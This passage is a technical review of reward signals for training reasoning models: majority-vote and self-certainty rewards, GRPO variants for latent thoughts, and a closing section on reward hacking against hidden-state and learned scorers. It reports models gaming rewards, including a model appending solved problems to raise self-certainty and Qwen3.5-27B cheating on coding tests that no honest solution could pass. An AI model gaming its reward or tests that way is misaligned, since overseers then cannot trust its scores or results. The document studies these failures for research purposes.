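This would also explain why small datasets are safer. He and colleagues suggest that a model can learn its answers to 32 problems one by one without changing much else, and they found that its overall behaviour changed less with small datasets. They also trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The model probably did not learn better mathematics from wrong answers, so the gain more likely came from habits such as finishing within the limit.

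### What defenders of these rewards say

Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority answer does less harm than one might expect, because most wrong attempts don't match it and correctly receive a reward of 0. They call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

The 92% reward accuracy is weak evidence that the rewards are useful. This model solved 12.9% of AIME problems in a single attempt, so giving every attempt a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Lucky hits also don't help the attempts that matter most, which are the correct ones on problems where the majority is wrong. These get 0 while the popular mistake gets 1, so GRPO makes them less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes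 a cycle in which the popular wrong answer gains votes each round.

Zhao and colleagues offer a different defence against exploitation, which is to compute self-certainty with the model in training so that the reward changes along with the model. When they computed it with a fixed copy of the original model, the trained model learned by about step 100 to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its self-certainty score, but its accuracy collapsed. With the updated reward, training stayed stable. They also found that after training with Intuitor, self-certainty better separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

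The updated reward probably delays the problem more than it prevents it. Zhao et al. trained for at most a couple of passes through MATH, and in the longer comparison by He et al., self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to decline, but it did decline. Intuitor's own results may show an early sign of this. After 10 steps, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, both slightly above its final scores, while scores from training on known answers kept improving. Code scores rose for longer, so stopping at step 10 would have lost some of the benefit.

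The method is also sensitive to its settings. Larger Qwen models collapsed at the start of training under the original recipe, so Zhao et al. simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses. Zhang et al. used the same 3-billion-parameter model, training problems and KL penalty as Intuitor, but saw a decline after about 20 steps. Differences in the prompt or learning rate may explain the discrepancy.

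He et al., several of whom also developed TTRL, offer a more modest defence of these rewards, recommending them only for adapting a model to a small set of test questions. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. This use is reasonable, but much narrower than the "unbounded lifelong learning" that the TTRL paper said its results made possible.

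Several newer methods try to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards every answer except the most common one, which isn't always correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still had no formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

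Other repairs bring back some form of checking. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers, so it no longer does without a verifier. He and colleagues had models check their own work on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, where solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Partway through training, the checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B, which has instruction training, went from just over 60% to more than 80%. It succeeded with both of the checking prompts they tried, while the version without instruction training succeeded with only one. He et al. class this as an external reward, although the same model did the checking.

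## Latent-GRPO and related methods: training latent reasoning on checked answers

A verifier provides the outside check that self-derived rewards lack. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used checked answers to train models that reason in latent thoughts. Their methods need labels and a verifier, but no separate scoring network. They don't settle whether latent thoughts carry reward information, because the verifier checks only the final answer, and the training could work even if the thoughts held no readable sign of correctness.

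### GRPO with four attempts

Most of these methods adapt GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the attempts earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

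| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All equal | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all four attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

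GRPO then makes the tokens in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

minus a KL penalty. The clip function limits $\rho$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a successful attempt earns nothing more once it is 20% likelier than it was at sampling. This lets the model make several updates from one batch of attempts without moving too far.

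### Two obstacles for latent thoughts

GRPO needs attempts at the same question to differ, but Coconut's latent thoughts are deterministic. If the model also picks the most likely answer tokens, every attempt earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) tested this setup as a control, and GRPO training left a Coconut model's accuracy on GSM8K unchanged at 27.29%.

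GRPO also needs a probability for each step to compute $\rho$, and Coconut's thoughts have none. Sampling the answer text would make some attempts differ, but the thoughts would still have no probabilities.

### Soft-GRPO: noise with a known probability

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, deal with both obstacles for soft thinking, where each latent thought is a blend of token embeddings. At each step, their method adds a random number $\xi_i$ to the log-probability of token $i$ and converts the noisy scores into weights:

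$$g_i = \log p_i + \xi_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{g_k/\tau}}$$

The next thought is the sum of the token embeddings, weighted by $w_i$. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so token $i$ has the highest noisy score with probability exactly $p_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the weight goes to the token with the highest noisy score.

Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4, and the noise is 0.2 for "add" and 1.0 for "subtract". The noisy scores are −0.31 and 0.08. At $\tau = 1$, "subtract" gets 60% of the weight, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it gets 98%.

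Soft-GRPO treats the noisy scores as the model's choice, which gives each thought a usable probability density. The log-density of Gumbel noise at $x$ is $-x - e^{-x}$, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(g) = \sum_i \left[-\Delta_i - e^{-\Delta_i}\right], \qquad \Delta_i = g_i - \log p_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the noise that would turn the current log-probability into the recorded score. As training changes $p_i$, the scores stay fixed and $\Delta_i$ changes, so the density before and after an update gives the ratio $\rho$.

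Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Averaged over the models and five maths benchmarks, Soft-GRPO scored 0.13 percentage points higher with one attempt than GRPO applied to written reasoning, which is too small a difference to matter. With 32 attempts, its coverage was 2.19 points higher.

The small difference may reflect how close these latent thoughts were to ordinary tokens. At the temperature used, $\tau = 0.1$, one token gets more than 90% of the weight about nine times in ten, even when the model is split evenly between two. Training collapsed at $\tau = 0.25$, which allows more blending. The type of noise also mattered. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, Gumbel noise led to an average accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 53.8% for Gaussian noise and 56.3% for soft thinking without training.

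### Latent-GRPO: three failures and their remedies

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-GRPO*, tried to train a model whose thoughts are real mixtures of tokens. They started from Latent-SFT, which is trained on worked solutions to reason in mixtures of its ten most likely tokens. They identified three ways reinforcement learning fails on such thoughts and proposed a fix for each.

**Leaving the range of valid thoughts.** Noise can push a latent thought outside the range that the model learned to handle, and the model may then never finish generating. Counting these unfinished attempts as wrong distorts the advantages of the others. For example, if one attempt is right, one is wrong and two never finish, the right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong one −0.58. Latent-GRPO leaves unfinished attempts out of the mean and standard deviation, so the other two get +1 and −1.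 It sets the unfinished attempts' own advantages to zero, so the model isn't penalised for producing them.

Starting from Latent-SFT is part of the solution, because Deng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone couldn't teach an ordinary model to reason in latent thoughts.

**Updates that oppose the reward.** The second failure comes from Soft-GRPO's density. Raising $\log p_i$ by a small amount lowers $\Delta_i$ by the same amount, so the derivative of $-\Delta_i - e^{-\Delta_i}$ with respect to $\log p_i$ is $1 - e^{-\Delta_i}$. Multiplying by the advantage gives the update to the token's log-probability:

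$$A\left(1 - e^{-\Delta_i}\right)$$

| $\Delta_i$ | Update in a good attempt ($A = 1$) | Update in a bad attempt ($A = -1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.72 | +1.72 |

When $\Delta_i$ is negative, a token becomes less likely after a good attempt and more likely after a bad one. At the first update, $\Delta_i$ equals the Gumbel noise, which is negative 37% of the time.

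Latent-GRPO makes all the noise positive by limiting each value to between −1.5 and 3 and then adding slightly more than 1.5. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so apart from the effect of the limits, the thoughts stay the same and only the updates differ. If a later update makes $\Delta_i$ negative, the method reverses the sign of that token's gradient. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting formula is a stand-in for an exact likelihood.

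The original updates may not have been wrong, though. Negative noise usually means that a token got less weight than normal, so if the attempt succeeded, making that token less likely could be correct. Soft-GRPO's updates also average to zero over the noise when the advantage is held fixed, as they should in a policy gradient.

The remedy doesn't fully align the updates with the reward either, because probabilities must add up to one and the tokens can't all become more likely. Suppose a good attempt blends two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\Delta$ is 1.6 for both. Each token's score gets a direct increase of 0.8. After accounting for the softmax, the first token's score changes by $0.8 - 0.9 \times 1.6 = -0.64$ and the second's by $+0.64$, so the token that was more likely becomes less likely after a success. The paper's appendix gives the formula for this calculation and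 notes that individual scores may fall. Experiments are therefore a better guide than the derivation to whether the remedy works.

**Rewarding two correct solutions can teach a latent model an unusable blend of them.** For example, one correct solution to 6 × 7 + 6 × 3 starts by adding 7 and 3, and another starts by multiplying 6 by 7. If training rewards both, a model that writes its reasoning can start with "7" half the time and "6" the other half, and either start can lead to the right answer. A latent model without added noise always produces the same first thought for a given problem. Rewarding both solutions pulls that thought towards a 50/50 blend of "7" and "6", and the model may have no correct way to continue from the blend.

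The supposed advantage of latent thoughts, holding several candidate steps at once, is the problem here.

The risk is greatest at the first thought, because at that point every attempt has only the same question to work from. So when several attempts are correct, Latent-GRPO reinforces the first thought of only the one with the highest average log-probability per step. It still reinforces the later thoughts of the other correct attempts.

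### Large gains on hard problems

For the hard benchmarks, Deng and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason in text and another to reason in latent thoughts, using the same worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning to each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average number of reasoning steps, where each token or latent thought counts as one step.

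| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Average | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, before GRPO | 67.40 | 13.39 | 6.77 | 32.07 | 29.91 | 4,798 |
| Written, after GRPO | 75.15 | 16.61 | 19.79 | 38.25 | 37.45 | 5,466 |
| Latent-SFT | 64.85 | 6.67 | 6.61 | 29.67 | 26.95 | 1,309 |
| Soft-GRPO | 60.60 | 6.20 | 3.59 | 27.12 | 24.38 | 1,491 |
| Latent-GRPO | 80.40 | 26.56 | 23.23 | 36.68 | 41.72 | 1,649 |

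Latent-GRPO raised the average by nearly 15 points and finished 4.3 points above written reasoning while using 3.3 times fewer steps. Soft-GRPO made the model worse. Standard GRPO made training collapse every time the researchers applied it directly to the Latent-SFT model, so they left it out of the table.

Latent-GRPO's gain over Latent-SFT is unlikely to be luck, because it is large on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its lead over written reasoning is less certain, because nearly four fifths of it comes from the two AIME contests, where Latent-GRPO solved about 15 of the 60 problems and written GRPO about 11. Written attempts at AIME 2024 averaged 7,500 tokens, close to the training limit of 8,192. If the tests had the same limit, it probably cut off many written answers. Majority-vote training brought the same base model to an even higher score on AIME 2024, but it trained on the contest's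 own questions.

On four easier benchmarks, Latent-GRPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy from 50.46% to 58.32%, about the same as written GRPO's 57.98%, and used 4.4 times fewer steps. About 60% of this gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 47.55% to 66.29%. A larger gain there is expected because the training questions were derived from GSM8K's training set. On SVAMP, written GRPO remained 4 points ahead.

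Adding Gumbel noise at answer time lowered Latent-GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME contests. But with 64 attempts at the higher noise setting, it solved at least half of the problems in each contest, compared with 23.3% and 30.0% for written GRPO.

The ablations support two of the three remedies. Without one-sided noise, accuracy fell sharply and training eventually collapsed on both easy and hard problems. Letting every correct attempt reinforce its first thought did less damage on easy problems, but made training on hard ones very unstable from early on. Deng and colleagues didn't separately test the remaining remedy, the handling of unfinished attempts. Written GRPO was also unstable, collapsing in the easy setting, while Latent-GRPO stayed stable for all 10,000 steps.

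Latent-GRPO is good evidence that training on checked answers can improve latent reasoning, at least in a model that has already learned to reason that way. It provides no evidence that latent thoughts contain reward information, because every advantage comes from the verifier. The model's probabilities only help choose between attempts that the verifier has already marked correct.

### Dropout as a source of variety

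Latent-GRPO works on blends of tokens, whose weights come from a probability distribution. Coconut's raw hidden states have no such distribution, so Jung's Dropout-GRPO uses dropout to vary its attempts. It draws one pattern of switched-off units for each attempt, keeps it fixed through all six latent thoughts, and restores it when updating the model's weights.

This removes the need for a probability for each thought. Once the pattern is fixed, the question and the weights determine the thoughts, so GRPO treats only the answer tokens as choices, and these have ordinary probabilities. The gradient passes back from those tokens through the latent thoughts to the weights, as it would through the layers of an ordinary model.

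With 32 attempts per question, the method raised the score of a Coconut version of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 27.29% to 29.01% on GSM8K, and from 41.67% to 44.00% on SVAMP. But the base model scored 62.47% on GSM8K before Coconut training, so reinforcement learning recovered less than 2 of the 35 points lost during that training. Jung says the result demonstrates that the approach is viable.

Even that small gain is uncertain, because the model may have trained on close variants of the problems it was tested on. Just under 2% of the reinforcement learning questions came from GSM8K-Hard, which consists of GSM8K's test questions with larger numbers.

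SLPO (Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization) also uses dropout but gives each thought a score that works like a probability. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, run the model four times from the same point with different dropout patterns. They compute the average $\mu$ of the four resulting thoughts and their variance $v$, and score the thought $h$ that the model actually used as if it came from a Gaussian distribution:

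$$\log \tilde\pi(h) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi v) - \frac{\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2}{2v}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $v$ fixed, a positive advantage pulls the average towards $h$ and a negative one pushes it away. Because this needs only hidden states, it works on Coconut and CODI without changing how they reason.

In SLPO, the model also controls when its latent reasoning stops. The researchers cut off each latent trajectory at every length from 3 to 12 thoughts, had the model answer from each point, and checked the answers. They trained a small stopping output to favour the lengths that gave right answers, then applied reinforcement learning to the whole system.

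The results below are average percentages over GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard and MultiArith, a set of simple word problems. Coverage is for 16 attempts.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.3 | 25.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 54.6 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 62.2 |

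Coverage rose on every benchmark for every model, but accuracy barely changed for CODI, the stronger system. With GPT-2, CODI went from 6 thoughts per question to nearly 12 and gained less than a tenth of a point in accuracy. The paper doesn't report results for the stopping output without the reinforcement learning that follows, so it is hard to tell how much SLPO's score for latent thoughts contributed.

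That score is a rough approximation because it assumes that dropout varies a thought equally in every direction, whereas You's earlier work on LatentRM found that dropout pushes thoughts in particular directions. The paper proves that an update will improve the expected reward if its direction is close enough to the true gradient and the step is small enough. It doesn't measure how close the update's direction is to the true gradient in practice.

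### Attempts at larger scale

*Latent-Space Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepLatent Reasoning, which trains a 1.3-billion-parameter assistant model to produce latent vectors. A frozen Llama-2-7B turns these vectors into written reasoning and an answer. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting. An extra training term keeps the assistant's latent trajectories from becoming too similar.

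The paper reports 55.4% on GSM8K and 22.1% on MATH, compared with 46.2% and 15.7% for GRPO applied to the 7B model's text. Freezing the larger model protects its existing abilities and lowers accuracy slightly, since training it as well raised the GSM8K score only to 56.1%.

These results are difficult to assess because the paper describes its method inconsistently. It attributes most of the method's savings to discarding weak latent trajectories before the 7B model decodes them, and reports that the method needs 18% as many passes through that model as GRPO. But the reward depends on the decoded answer, and the paper's pseudocode decodes every trajectory. The paper also uses the probability ratio of a latent trajectory without explaining how to compute that probability.

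*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test at this scale. Its system, Switch, is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes most of its reasoning as text but can enter and leave a Coconut-style latent mode by producing special tokens. Attempts differ because the text is sampled. The preceding text fully determines the latent thoughts, so GRPO computes probability ratios only for text tokens, and the gradient passes back through the thoughts as it does in Dropout-GRPO.

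| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Text tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 46.6 | 76.1 | 10 |
| Switch, before GRPO | 66.7 | 80.2 | 1,433 |
| Switch, after GRPO | 79.3 | 89.2 | 1,721 |
| Written reasoning, without GRPO | 80.6 | 88.6 | 2,079 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped Switch, but much of the improvement may be in its written reasoning. Switch still writes over 1,700 tokens per problem, and the share of problems on which it entered latent mode fell from 81% to 58% after training, even though the reward included a bonus for correct answers that used latent mode. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to use latent mode where it helps, but it may equally have learned that writing was often safer.

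The comparison with written reasoning also favours Switch, because the written version was trained without reinforcement learning. Comparing Switch with a version trained with GRPO on text alone would show whether the latent mode improves accuracy.

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach to tasks with many turns. Its reward gives successful attempts a larger bonus the more turns they reason through in latent form, and penalises failed attempts for overusing latent reasoning. Rewards like these teach a model when to use latent reasoning as well as how to do it, so it is harder to attribute gains to better latent thoughts.

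### Giving credit to individual thoughts

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy measure of the preceding thought's quality. In *Latent Thought Credit*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by sampling several answers after each complete latent thought sequence and scoring the sequence by their average reward.

Suppose one line of latent reasoning leads to the right answer 75% of the time and another does so 25% of the time. With one answer from each, the better line scores higher in only 56% of comparisons, and most of the rest are ties. With four answers from each, it scores higher in 89%. LatentRM's labels rely on the same idea, but LatentRM uses them to train a scorer, whereas Latent Thought Credit uses the averages directly as rewards.

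When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with eight answers per question, splitting them evenly across two latent sequences led to 84.46% on GSM8K, compared with 82.49% for four sequences. But with only two sequences, normalising unequal scores always gives the higher one the same positive advantage and the lower one the matching negative advantage, so a narrow difference counts as much as a wide one.

The full method averaged 70.2% with the 3B model and 75.3% with a 7B version across five maths and science benchmarks. Written GRPO averaged 68.5% at both sizes. The 7B comparison is misleading, because written GRPO scored 61.1% on ARC-Challenge with the 7B model and 81.8% with the 3B model, which suggests something went wrong in the larger run. Without that benchmark, the lead at 7B falls from 6.8 points to 3.2. HRPO, an earlier method for training latent reasoning by reinforcement learning, scored within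 about a point of Latent Thought Credit at both sizes.

Other methods divide the credit more finely. Looped models like Huginn normally predict the next token from only the last pass through the loop. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) applies the output head to the earlier passes too, so each pass has its own probability for the chosen token and the reward can reach all of them. For visual reasoning, *LUT* (2026) gives more credit to the latent thoughts that the answer attends to most. Attention is only a proxy for how much a thought helped, since a wrong answer can attend heavily to the thought that caused the error.

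All of these methods still rely on checked answers to determine correctness. A hidden-state scorer could in principle estimate a thought's value without sampling several answers from it, and Du and colleagues suggested using their LRM's scores as a training reward. This would save computation, but training would push the model toward high scores from a fallible scorer that reads the same hidden states the training changes.

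## Reward hacking when hidden states are scored

Reward hacking means getting a higher score without better quality. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with a text reward model that grades each step of a maths solution. One step required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. No such number exists, but the reward model gave the step a score of 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer.

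Hidden-state scorers make mistakes too, and the harm these do depends on what the optimiser can change. If it only chooses among finished attempts, the worst it can do is pick one whose score is too high. If it adjusts the latent vectors, it can create states that score too high and that the model would never have reached by itself. Training the weights is riskier still, because the weights produce both the vectors being scored and the behaviour that the score is supposed to measure.

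### How hard best-of-N pushes

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is a common measure of how strongly the selection pushes. Suppose no two attempts get the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's attempts that score below a given one. For a random attempt, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. The KL divergence is the average of the log-density:

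$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| Attempts | KL divergence | Square root of the KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper limit and can far exceed the true divergence. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large $N$ is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. Huginn's 20 attempts at a SVAMP problem were all right or all wrong 94% of the time, so selection changed its answers much less than the formula's KL of 2.05 suggests.

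Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pressure grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against the small ones, and tracked the large one's score as the true quality. For best-of-N, the gain in true quality followed

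$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the price of the KL penalty.) Quality rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at about 1,400 attempts, so a test that stopped at 20 would show only improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 attempts and then confirmed its predictions with 60,000.

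Noise in the scorer explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An attempt that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. But this kind of noise can't make average quality fall as the score rises, so the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested must have had other kinds of error too.

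Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. It found that the curve Gao and colleagues had reported for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to the theory. They find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

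$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and $K$ is the KL budget. The idea is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normally distributed values is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. Beyond that point, a larger KL budget adds risk without adding much gain.

They trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 responses. The rule fitted the peak gains well, but for the smallest scorer a plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

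### Accuracy that falls as N grows

SWIFT was trained on 48,000 labelled answers per dataset. The logarithm of 48,000 is 10.8, and 64 attempts give a KL of only 3.17, so the rule suggests that 64 attempts should be safe. The rule is only a rough guide here because SWIFT's labels aren't comparisons and many of them may be irrelevant to a given question. A large training set also isn't enough by itself. Math-Shepherd-7B, one of the text reward models that Guo and colleagues compared with SWIFT, was trained on about 450,000 answers and still failed well before 64 attempts.

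The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, and on AQuA-RAT with Ministral-8B.

| Dataset and scorer | One attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Math-Shepherd | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| GSM8K, Skywork | 53.0 | 77.2 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K, SWIFT | 53.0 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| AQuA-RAT, Eurus as released | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
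| AQuA-RAT, Eurus after fine-tuning | 56.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| AQuA-RAT, SWIFT | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

When Math-Shepherd was used to select from 64 attempts, accuracy was nearly 10 points lower than with a single attempt. SWIFT's accuracy never fell by more than a point when the number of attempts rose from 4 to 16 or from 16 to 64, across three maths datasets and three models.

Suitable training data seems to explain most of SWIFT's stability, and the other rows are evidence against the idea that hidden states are harder to game than text. Skywork reads only text, and it kept improving. The Eurus results are stronger evidence, because fine-tuning the same text model on suitable answers turned a collapse into a steady gain of about 15 points.

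*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes on the hidden states of Gemma-3-12B to choose among the model's attempts to correct or withdraw false claims. The success rate was still rising at 256 attempts, where the KL divergence from unselected sampling is at most 4.55, and was nearly 15 points higher than when Gemma graded the same attempts in words.

Even 256 attempts is few compared with the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used. LTO's main experiments stopped at 20, which puts very little optimisation pressure on the LRM, and LTO's KL term can only weaken the selection further. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how reliable the LRM would be under a stronger optimiser.

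### Moving the vectors

A linear scorer shows what changes when an optimiser can edit the hidden states. Let the score be $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ the scorer's weights. Moving $h$ a distance $c$ in the direction of $w$ gives

$$w \cdot \left(h + c\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) = w \cdot h + c\,\lVert w \rVert$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (1, 0)$, the score $w \cdot h$ is 3. Moving $h$ 10 units along $w$ takes it to $(7, 8)$ and raises the score to 53. Moving further raises the score without limit. The calculation doesn't involve the answer, which might improve, get worse or stay the same.

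SWIFT's score is a weighted average of linear rewards, so an optimiser could raise it without limit by shifting every token's state along the reward weights. The LRM's score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but a score close to 1 would be just as uninformative if the optimiser had reached it by shifting the states to raise the score. Neither Du and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried to optimise vectors against their scorers.

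The direction of a scorer's weights can still matter to behaviour. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B that separates reasoning about cheating on a coding test from reasoning that declines to cheat. The model cheated on 27% of tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Limiting how far its states could go in the cheating direction cut this to 3% or less, without a significant loss of ability on normal tasks. (A written instruction against cheating did about as well, at 2%.)

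That result is convincing because Meek and colleagues measured cheating in the model's actions. Their intervention directly sets the hidden state's position along the direction, so a lower reading there would not have shown that the model cheated less. Any method that steers latent thoughts towards a higher score also needs a measure of success that is independent of that score.

**KL penalties.** A KL penalty stops the score from rising without limit, provided the latent thoughts have probabilities. Suppose a thought is an average vector plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, and the optimiser shifts the average by $\Delta$. The KL divergence is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, so the goal is to maximise

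$$w \cdot \Delta - \beta\,\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\beta$ is again the price of the penalty. The best shift is $\Delta = \sigma^2 w/\beta$, which raises the score by $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2/\beta$. If $\sigma\lVert w\rVert = 1$, the score rises by 1 at $\beta = 1$ and by 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. The KL at $\beta = 0.1$ is 50, far more than best-of-N could ever reach in practice.

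The penalty limits how far the thoughts move but doesn't improve the direction they move in. Gao and colleagues found something similar when training text models. Their KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the quality achieved at a given KL, although they caution that this may depend on the settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

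A limit on step length that is safe for random noise may be much too loose for a directed search. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension typically has a length of about $64\sigma$, but most of that length is in directions that don't affect the score. If the scorer is linear with weight vector $w$, one random vector typically changes the score by about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, and the best of 20 raises it by about $1.9\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. A step of the same length along $w$ raises it by about $64\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. LTPO's search is mostly random, which makes it inefficient but probably also prevents the worst overoptimisation.

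An optimiser could also reject hidden states unlike those the model normally produces. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some support for this. Across 15 datasets and four language models, reward-hacked responses were outliers in a reward model's compressed internal representation, while normal responses stayed close to those of the model before reinforcement learning. Such a check could catch a state pushed far along $w$. It can't catch every error, because a model's ordinary wrong answers also come with normal hidden states, and the scorer may overrate some of those states.

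### Training a generator against a frozen scorer

The clearest example of a model gaming a latent-space scorer comes from video generation. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which makes a video by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation. Their scorer scores that representation while it is still noisy, using features from the generator's early layers. They trained the scorer on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and then trained the generator to get higher scores from it.

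Without any other restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 training steps and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues then added a loss that kept the generator close to real videos:

| Training step | Score | Amount of motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

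The restraint slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The score kept rising while most of the motion disappeared. Subject consistency improved, but this is easy when little in the video moves. By step 500, the scorer rated generated videos well above real ones (0.753 versus 0.554), and the generated videos had clustered in a small region of its feature space.

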